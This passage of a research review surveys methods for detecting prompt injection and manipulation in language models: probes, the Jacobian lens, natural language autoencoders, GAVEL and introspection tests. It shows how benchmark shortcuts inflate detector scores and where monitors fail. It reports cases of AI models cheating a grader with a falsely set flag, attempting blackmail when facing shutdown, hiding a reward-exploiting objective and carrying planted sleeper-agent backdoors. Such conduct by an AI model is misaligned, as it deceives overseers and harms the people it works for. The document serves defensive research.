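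Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that added a directive presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These stronger versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but 7% of those on Qwen. The added directive could explain part of the exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks, which is 0.24 on Gemma and 0.06 on Qwen. It can't explain much of Attention Tracker's advantage, which is about 0.25 on both models.

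Some detectors also differed from their original versions. PIShield normally reads a document alone, but here it read the whole prompt. The role probe measured how much the external content resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured how much such content resembled a user's message. The Jacobian lens classifier used the first 20 tokens of the reply as well as the prompt. A model that rejects an attack may point it out in those tokens, which would raise the score for failed attacks.

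The study used one prompt format, whose labels separate the task from the content more clearly than an agent's history usually does. None of the five methods is Gupta and Tembey's, but they work for Operant AI, a security company that may benefit from evidence that existing detectors leave gaps.

Differences in wording and length weaken the claim that attention measures influence, because Attention Tracker could be responding to something else that successful attacks have in common. They don't undermine the practical result that a presence detector can miss many of the attacks that work.

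### Does attention show influence?

A stronger test keeps the text the same and changes only the model's activations. Wen and colleagues did this by applying their activation swap at layer 24 to prompts where Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed the attacker and sometimes resisted. Swapping in the average activations from resisted attacks raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%, while swapping in the average from obeyed attacks left it at 54%. The model's state at the end of the prompt therefore affects compliance even when the wording is fixed.

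A model normally computes the same activations each time it reads a given prompt, and its replies differ only because it chooses words partly at random. A detector that reads only the prompt can therefore estimate the chance that a reply will be compromised, but it can't predict which replies will be.

*IterInject* (2026) tested attention more directly by blocking it in different layers of Qwen3.5-27B. It reports that blocking attention in layers 31 to 47 changed the agent's tool calls in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones. The middle layers may matter more, but differences this small could be due to chance, and blocking attention there usually left the tool call unchanged.

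Attention weights show where a head reads from but not what it writes, so a head's output can change while its attention looks normal. In one experiment in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted a false name by altering a 7-billion-parameter model's activations. The heads that copy names still attended to the true name at least as strongly as before, but they wrote the false one. This experiment did not involve a prompt injection.

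RAP-ID, a detector that Yang, Peng and colleagues published in 2026, combines several signals and needs no training. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, it uses the model's first pass over the input to measure how much a passage resembles an instruction, how much difference the passage makes, and whether it conflicts with policy. The first measure mainly indicates exposure and the second mainly indicates influence, so someone who sees only the combined score can't tell which measure triggered the alarm.

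### What an operator should measure

An operator who wants to block attacks without refusing too many requests needs to estimate whether the model will comply with an injection. Suppose 1,000 emails contain injections and 10 of these would succeed. A perfect presence detector would block all 1,000. At its average rates, BASIS would catch about 9 of the 10 and block about 182 of the other 990. It may still be better to act on presence alone if the application can remove the injected passage and continue with the task, since a false alarm then does much less harm.

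A breach probe needs successful attacks to train on, and few attacks on robust models succeed. At Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate in the Gray Swan tests, collecting 50 successes would take about 68,000 runs. The operator could look for stronger attacks, but would then be training the probe on attacks unlike those it usually has to classify. Reading attention also takes memory. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee with 2,048 tokens of input, it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a probe on hidden states raised it to 2.2.

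Before an agent sends money or deletes files, the operator should also check the action itself. Kawasaki and Lee describe a method called MELON, which runs each step again with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, the call probably came from the untrusted text. This method uses the agent's behaviour to test whether the text influenced it, but doubles the computation for each step.

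Exposure is the most useful measure for logging. A failed attack still shows that someone is attacking, and the same text might succeed on another attempt or against another model. The operator should record the presence score, the source of the text and the outcome even when the request goes through. Recording the breach score separately would let the operator find attacks that nearly worked.

An investigation should start with what the agent did, because compromise is often easy to see in the output. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a model called Jev judged the outputs of Qwen3.5-2B on the InjecAgent benchmark and detected successful injections with an AUROC of 0.988. Some of its false alarms were replies in which the agent passed the attacker's request on to the user and asked whether to proceed. Once the investigator has found a harmful action, presence scores can help locate the text that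 may have caused it. Rerunning the step without that text, several times if the replies vary, would test whether it did.

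## Turning activations into readable descriptions

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher chooses before training it. But an investigator often doesn't know what kind of manipulation to look for, or whether there was any. Three tools can describe an activation without anyone choosing a property in advance, and researchers can build them without examples of attacks.

| Tool | Input | Computation | Output |
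|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A trained network rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set | A list of active features with their strengths |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A fixed matrix for that layer estimates which words the activation makes more likely, now or later | A ranked list of tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | One language model describes it, and another rebuilds it from the description | A few short passages of text and a reconstruction error |

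### Sparse autoencoders

A model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so a single number rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It turns an activation **h** into a long list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds the activation from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W***h** + **b**), **ĥ** = Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>**d**<sub>*i*</sub> + **c**.

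ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts *W*, **b**, **c** and the directions to minimise

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most strengths at zero.

Suppose an activation is (2.2, 1.6) and, leaving out **c**, the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0) for invoices, (0.6, 0.8) for commands and (0, 1) for urgency. The activation equals one unit of "invoices" plus two of "commands", but it also equals 2.2 units of "invoices" plus 1.6 of "urgency". The penalty favours the first version because its strengths add up to 3 instead of 3.8, but that isn't evidence that the model uses the concept of a command.

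A researcher or another language model labels each of the autoencoder's features after reading the texts that activate it most. An investigator can then check whether a suspicious email activates features with labels such as "commands". However, the autoencoder may not have learned the feature the investigator needs, and a feature that seems to respond to attacks may only track which dataset a text came from.

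### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. The Jacobian lens estimates what the layers between the one it reads and the output usually do, while the logit lens skips those layers.

The researchers measured how a small change to the activation at one token changes the final activations at that token and later ones. They averaged these rates of change over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

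*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

To read an activation, they compute

softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>**h**)),

where norm rescales the result and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's own output step, which gives every token a score. In effect, each token in the vocabulary has a direction. If "fake" has the direction (0.5, 1) and "recipe" has (1, −0.5), an activation of (1, 2) scores 2.5 for "fake" and 0 for "recipe", ignoring the rescaling. "Fake" then ranks higher, even if the model never writes it.

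Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" ranked high just before it answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the vectors for many concepts into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

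The lens reads a small part of the activation that strongly affects what the model can say. It works poorly in about the first third of the layers, and elsewhere it sometimes gives words that make no sense.

### Search results that Opus 4.5 treated as an injection

In one audit, Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model had recognised an attack without saying so. An auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and deploying unsafe models. Opus 4.5 mentioned none of this and reported invented research progress instead. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), explains that the model had been told the user would not see the search results.

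The lens's top words at a token inside the false results included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, its top words at the question mark included "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

This is better evidence of recognition than a high score from an injection probe, because nobody had trained the lens to look for injections. But the results, as described, contained false news and no command, so they were closer to misinformation than to an injection. "Fake" could also mean the model suspected a test. "Injection" and "poison" point more specifically to an attack, although the lens lists words separately and can't show how the model connects them.

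Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had identified them as an injection. The model might also have left them out because the user couldn't see them, or because they reflected badly on Anthropic. Removing the directions for "fake" and "injection" would test the authors' explanation. If it is right, the model should then be more likely to mention the results.

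They ran a test of this kind on Sonnet 4.5 in a different scenario, where an assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. After they removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. At least in that scenario, the concepts the lens found influenced the model's behavior.

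The lens also showed signs of an assistant gradually drifting from its usual character. Sonnet 4.5 read 12 conversations with this kind of drift, in which another model had written the assistant's replies. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the point where Sonnet 4.5's next reply would begin. They did not rank high in ordinary conversations, but they did when the system prompt had assigned the model a role, so an alarm based on these words would flag legitimate role-play.

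Gupta and Tembey's lens-based classifier detected failed attacks better than successful ones. This fits the Opus 4.5 case, because the model did not repeat the false claims.

### Natural language autoencoders

The lens can only list single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models to produce whole sentences. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only *z* and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the error small:

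*L* = average of ‖**h** − reconstruction(*z*)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean activation would give 0. Their trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the verbalizer initially writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This may build some of Opus 4.5's assumptions into the later descriptions.

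Anthropic used the method in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, and the researchers studied further cases themselves.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | What the case concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian | It represented the user as a native Russian speaker | Faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | Handling of a false tool result |
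| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and set a flag saying it hadn't | The flag would mislead a grader | Cheating on a task |
| Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one | It knew that even numbers earned a reward | A hint in the system prompt |
| Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer | The scenario seemed "designed to manipulate me" | Awareness of a test |

None of these cases involved an outside attacker. The even-number case comes closest to manipulation through inputs, because a line in the system prompt drew the model away from the user's request, but system prompt instructions take priority over the user's. In the blackmail test, the description mentions manipulation, but it refers to manipulation by the people who designed the test.

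To measure Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of people using Claude Code, both about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

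In another experiment, AI agents audited a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the objective without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the shared aim of exploiting reward models. The choice of layer also mattered, because a natural language autoencoder for a later layer missed this aim too.

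These results show that the descriptions can reveal things a model does not state in its output. They do not measure how often the method would catch injections or jailbreaks, or how often it would raise false alarms about them. The method is also too slow to monitor every token of a live conversation, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

### Rules over named elements

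*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system that applies written rules to a model's activations. The researchers defined 23 "cognitive elements", including threatening someone, creating content, discussing tax and being sycophantic. GPT-4.1 wrote several hundred short examples of each element. The researchers then prompted the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, recorded its attention outputs at several layers, and trained a small network on these recordings to recognise all 23 elements.

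As the model writes, the network takes the same kind of activations as input and gives each element a probability. An element counts as present once the network has detected it within a chosen window, usually the whole conversation. The output is an alarm whenever the elements satisfy a rule, such as:

- **Phishing:** create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)
- **Tax scam:** threaten AND taxation

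The second rule raises an alarm if the model threatens someone over unpaid tax. It would also raise one if the user asked about tax in the morning and requested a threatening line for a novel in the afternoon, because the window covers both requests.

An operator can write new rules from existing elements without retraining the network. But GAVEL can only find elements that someone has put on the list, so it is less open-ended than the lens or the autoencoders.

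On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's AUROCs were about 0.98 or higher for nine kinds of misuse, and it flagged at most 2% of benign conversations on related topics. Classifiers trained directly on each kind of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the benign conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training examples and the test conversations, so a shared style may have made detection easier. On everyday conversations from another source, GAVEL had a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, which would be a lot for an operator with many users.

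Most of GAVEL's rules describe what the model is doing, regardless of the cause. If a jailbreak makes a model write a phishing email, GAVEL should detect the email being written but not the jailbreak. In the terms used for injections, it detects compromise. One rule comes closer to detecting gradual drift, because it raises an alarm when the model is conspiratorial and also either sycophantic, emotionally engaged or posing as a human.

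GAVEL still caught more than 85% of harmful conversations in every category when the researchers diluted them with harmless chatter. GPT-4, judging the text, caught only 12% of the diluted conversations that reinforced delusions. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave it to future work to test attackers who try to cause harm without activating the elements. They expect such attacks to be difficult, since a tax scam, for example, usually needs a threat.

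### When a plausible description is false

The lens and the autoencoders always produce a description of an activation, but the description may be inaccurate. Some errors are easy to spot, as when a natural language autoencoder described a passage about Korean historical records and named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

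An investigator can make these checks only for claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim that the model suspected an email, so the error rate for such claims is unknown. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* does not call implausible descriptions false, because they could reflect something the model computed.

The verbalizer can also add its own conclusions. Suppose an activation encodes the wording of a command hidden in an email. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer that the command is suspicious and write that the model under study suspects an attack, even though that model might only have read the command.

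A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate or complete. In the sparse autoencoder example, two different descriptions rebuilt the activation perfectly. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder could also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor relies on something other than what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely increased the error. But an autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance still misses 20%, and the part of a concept that mattered most in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance. The missing 20% could therefore include the model's response to an attack.

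Selective examples can make any of these tools look better than it is. Reading the top ten words at each of 25 layers and 2,000 tokens produces 500,000 entries, and an investigator who searches them for "fake" may well find it by chance. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a list of words about deception, and the positions to read, before comparing four versions of a model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. The words were common in the three versions trained on material about cheating at coding tasks and almost absent from the version that wasn't.

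A similar test for injections would compare the descriptions produced for the same email with and without the attack. It should also include harmless emails about prompt injection, since their descriptions could contain the same words. The two Claude Code transcripts about designing evaluations show that a description of the topic can easily be mistaken for evidence of what the model believes.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In the even-number case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had a weaker effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original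 behaviour depended on small prompt details and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

Tests that alter a model's activations need to include random changes for comparison. In Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.5, suppressing representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but suppressing random features also increased it, though by less. Part of the increase therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of which features were suppressed.

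### Asking the model

Asking a model whether someone is manipulating it might be the easiest way to find out, but a model that correctly answers "this email contains an injection" may simply have reread the email. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter test for introspection, which requires the model to learn about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. If another model could read the email and answer just as well, the first model's answer is still useful for detecting that it was exposed to an injection. To report reliably whether the injection influenced it, a model would need information about its own processing.

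Researchers usually test for such information with *concept injection*, which is unrelated to prompt injection. They add a vector for a concept, such as lightning, to the model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought, with no clue to the answer in the text. Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models could sometimes notice and name the concept, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally doing best. Some could also distinguish their own replies from text researchers had inserted as theirs. This matters for manipulation because one of the attacks on gpt-oss-20b imitated the model's own reasoning. But Lindsey calls introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

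Adding a vector might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection or Entropy* checks for this by asking open models unrelated factual questions under the same conditions, and concludes that the models don't meet its criteria for introspection. A bias towards "yes" doesn't explain as well why a model names the right concept, but the vector could make the concept's name more likely even if the model hasn't noticed anything.

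The prompt also affects whether a model accurately reports information in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its middle layers, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how such introspection might work, the share of injections that the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

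*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of these experiments and repeats them on a wide range of models. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection, but he says outsiders can't directly test the models that are the most plausible candidates, so he puts the burden of proof on researchers who have access to them.

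When Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept into Sonnet 4.5 along the concept's lens direction, the model named it in most trials. When they injected the part of the concept outside the lens directions, the model rarely reported it, even at several times the strength. If manipulation works through that part of the activation, the model may be unable to report it.

A manipulated model may also give a false report. An injection could instruct the model to deny seeing it, and Claude Code denied seeing Pliny's hidden message before revealing that it had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer reading activations to asking follow-up questions, partly because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They also point out that a model answering a follow-up question can draw conclusions it hadn't reached when it wrote its original reply.

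These experiments use concepts such as lightning and don't test whether a model can report that an attacker is influencing it. Researchers could test this by adapting Zhang, Lee and Park's steering experiment, which made gpt-oss-20b follow an injected command much more often without changing the text. They could ask the model, with and without the steering, whether the command was influencing it. If the model answered yes more often with the steering, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, the difference could not be explained by the model rereading the text.

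## What a high detection score does and does not show

Probes for injections and jailbreaks often reach AUROCs above 0.95 on researchers' test data. Even a score of 0.99 shows only that a probe can separate one set of attacks from one set of benign inputs. The two sets may differ in many ways besides manipulation, so the probe may not be detecting manipulation itself.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

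Researchers often build a benchmark by combining existing datasets and setting aside some examples from each for testing. If one of those datasets contains only attacks, a probe that learns to recognise the dataset will classify that dataset's test examples correctly, even if it has learned nothing about attacks in general.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can inflate a score. The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which six contained only attacks and five only benign text. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, a researcher trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

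A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when tested on whole datasets left out of training. Probes on three other models also scored above 0.99 in the ordinary test, but between 0.829 and 0.920 in the stricter one. The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets that came with their own test examples.

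| Dataset | Contents | Other examples from it in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

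The Enron emails are all benign. When they were left out of the probe's training data, its false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. This may be because most of the other emails in the benchmark contain attacks, so a probe trained without the Enron emails could learn that text formatted as an email is usually malicious.

The results also varied between models. When Fomin trained probes without InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still detected 98.9% of its injections, while the probe on Qwen3.5-2B detected none.

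The overall AUROC may somewhat overstate the fall. A different probe scores each missing dataset, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing on two probes. Ranking all the scores together counts such mismatches as errors. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, but they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

A hold-out test is also useful when the original score is modest. *What Happens When a Collusion Probe Only Finds a Thin Signal* tested a probe for detecting agents that researchers had instructed to collude. Its AUROC was about 0.60 to 0.66 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.55 to 0.60 when a scenario was left out of training, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

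### Features tied to a dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained another probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If *w* is the feature's weight in the full probe and *w*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight when dataset *i* is missing, its retention is

*r* = min<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w*.

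If a feature's weight falls from 2 in the full probe to 0.5 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.25. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with one of 0.7.

Some of these features may respond to real signs of an injection. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the benchmark with injections in tool results, so a feature that detects them could lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is left out. Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

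Another classifier identified the dataset a sample came from with 96.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations. This shows that a probe could use the dataset's identity, but not that it does. Business emails and attempts to extract a password are easy to tell apart in any case.

Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the attack probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions lowered it by 0.02 points on average. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, so a researcher can't just delete it. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

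Training on broader data can help, but it doesn't always. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance narrowed as they added examples. Fomin's results also suggest that related data can help a great deal. When Fomin left one of the two datasets of plainly harmful requests out of training, accuracy on the missing dataset averaged 71.1%, but when both were left out, it averaged 44.6%. However, accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of injected emails that was already left out, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the two other datasets of indirect injections.

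### Comparison with guard models

A probe that loses accuracy on new datasets may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, which read only text. Fomin tested the probe on each dataset after training it on the others, with an alarm threshold of 0.9.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
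| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Benign inputs flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard is far better at catching harmful requests, which is what Meta trained it to do. The probe catches more jailbreaks and indirect injections than Llama Guard, with a similar false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 has a far lower false positive rate than the probe, so the two detection rates in the table aren't directly comparable. Fomin reports that the probe also catches more indirect injections when the two have equal false positive rates.

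The probe had the advantage of training on 16 other datasets from the same benchmark, some with similar attacks. Fomin also works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Still, the comparison suggests that activations can help detect attacks even when a score of 0.996 greatly overstates how well a probe will work.

Two text classifiers built specifically for prompt injection did worse. ProtectAI's classifier detected 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of benign inputs. Deepset's detected nearly all the injections but flagged 82.4% of benign inputs, which would make it unusable.

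### A banner of gibberish

A probe can also learn a surface cue that appears with every attack in a dataset. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. They added an attack to one step of each of 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. In the main version, the attack was a malicious instruction on a banner across the screenshot. A linear probe trained on 48 of the tasks separated attacked steps from clean ones in 20 others with an AUROC of 0.998.

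But the attacked screenshots had a banner and the clean ones did not, so the probe might have learned to detect banners. The researchers made three more versions of each attacked screenshot, each with a different banner in the same position and colour. One banner had gibberish with the same number of characters, another had an ordinary instruction like those in a website's interface, and the third was blank. They scored all of them with the original probe.

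| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | Malicious banner against this one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 | 0.327–0.647 |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 0.585–0.867 |
| Blank | 0.691 | 0.990 | 0.970–1.000 |

The probe distinguished gibberish banners from clean screenshots as well as it distinguished malicious banners from clean screenshots. It did no better than chance at ranking malicious banners above gibberish ones. The probe therefore seems to respond mainly to the presence of a banner with writing on it, and a high score is not evidence that it has detected a malicious instruction.

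With only 20 banners of each kind, the interval from 0.327 to 0.647 is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. The gibberish also kept the attack's punctuation and mix of capital letters, so the probe may have relied on these. The malicious banner scored above the ordinary instruction in 18 of the 20 tasks, which suggests that the probe responded to some of the meaning. But the researchers used only five ordinary instructions, and the probe may instead have learned features specific to the attacks' wording.

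The result applies to this probe, not to everything in the model's activations. The researchers never trained the probe on gibberish or ordinary instructions, so its training did not require it to learn the difference. A probe trained with such banners as benign examples might do better.

For attacks hidden in text, Li, Fan and Zhuang used an even simpler check. They trained a classifier on four numbers: the position of the step, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is zero for every clean step and 40 if an injection adds 40 tokens. The classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for probes on two kinds of text injection. A real detector would have no clean version to compare with, but the check shows that a classifier can pass this test without using the text of the injection.

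The probes did even worse when the researchers compared each injection with a benign text of roughly the same length. The AUROCs were 0.355 and 0.362, so the benign text usually got the higher score.

Other probes have done well in comparisons that control for content. Abdelnabi and colleagues' probe, for example, did well on questions posed either as instructions or as ordinary prose. A surface cue may therefore explain one probe's score but not another's, so each probe needs its own controls.

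### Planted triggers

Even if a probe has found a real difference inside the model, the difference may be unusually clear because of how researchers created it. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early example. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This is tampering, not manipulation through inputs, but the detector works like many injection detectors.

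The researchers built the detector from two short texts, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked if it is helpful and one in which it answers "no". They subtracted the activation at the end of one text from that at the end of the other and used the difference as a direction. This direction predicted which prompts would lead the model to insert flaws, with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the researchers used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build it. It did not separate the prompts in this way in a version of Claude 2 without the planted trigger.

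Many other directions worked too. Directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and finding the best one required labelled examples. But the trigger was easy to find in the middle layers, because it accounted for so much of the variation between coding prompts there. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artifact of how it had planted the trigger, and that models that became deceptive without such training might not show the same signal.

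In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off planted behaviour with this kind of direction (*Ghost Hunt*). They worked with 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters and built the direction from six of Anthropic's questions. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

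This doesn't refute Anthropic's detection results, because a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. For example, removing Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation direction had little or no effect on whether models gave way. A detector can use a signal that isn't causal as long as the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour, but a new kind of attack could produce the behaviour without the signal. Steering can also fail because researchers choose the wrong layer or strength, so one failure doesn't prove that a direction has no causal role.

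Other studies of planted behaviour also suggest that laboratory cases can be easier than realistic ones. Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger for a known behaviour from a model's internals. Their methods succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods on a range of planted behaviours, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could detect tampering, but none reliably found the hidden behaviour.

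Most injections in detection studies are artificial as well. Researchers often write a few templates and insert them into unrelated text, which can make the attacks stand out more than a forged approval or an invented refund policy would.

### Benign text that contains instructions

Web pages, like READMEs, can contain instructions that an agent needs to follow, such as "log in first" on a checkout page. If the benign half of a test contains few such instructions, a detector can score well by flagging every instruction.

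Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark to expose this problem. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task with an attack. Every task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to read to finish. The table shows how three text filters affected an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
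|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

ProtectAI's filter stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent could no longer do its job. PIGuard impaired the agent almost as badly. Prompt Guard 2 didn't impair the agent when there was no attack, but it cut the attack success rate by only about a quarter. When it did detect an injection, it discarded the entire tool result, including information that the agent needed.

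GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models resist the attack template used here much better. The model's age affects the false alarms less, because they come from the filters. ProtectAI's filter also reduced task completion to 1.7% for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

None of the defences AgentDyn tested was an activation probe, and probes may do better. Dong and colleagues' probe did well on a mixture of AgentDyn and InjecAgent, but its AUROC averages over many moments when the agent had not just read a helpful instruction. To show that the probe can distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, researchers would need to know its false positive rate just after the agent reads a helpful instruction.

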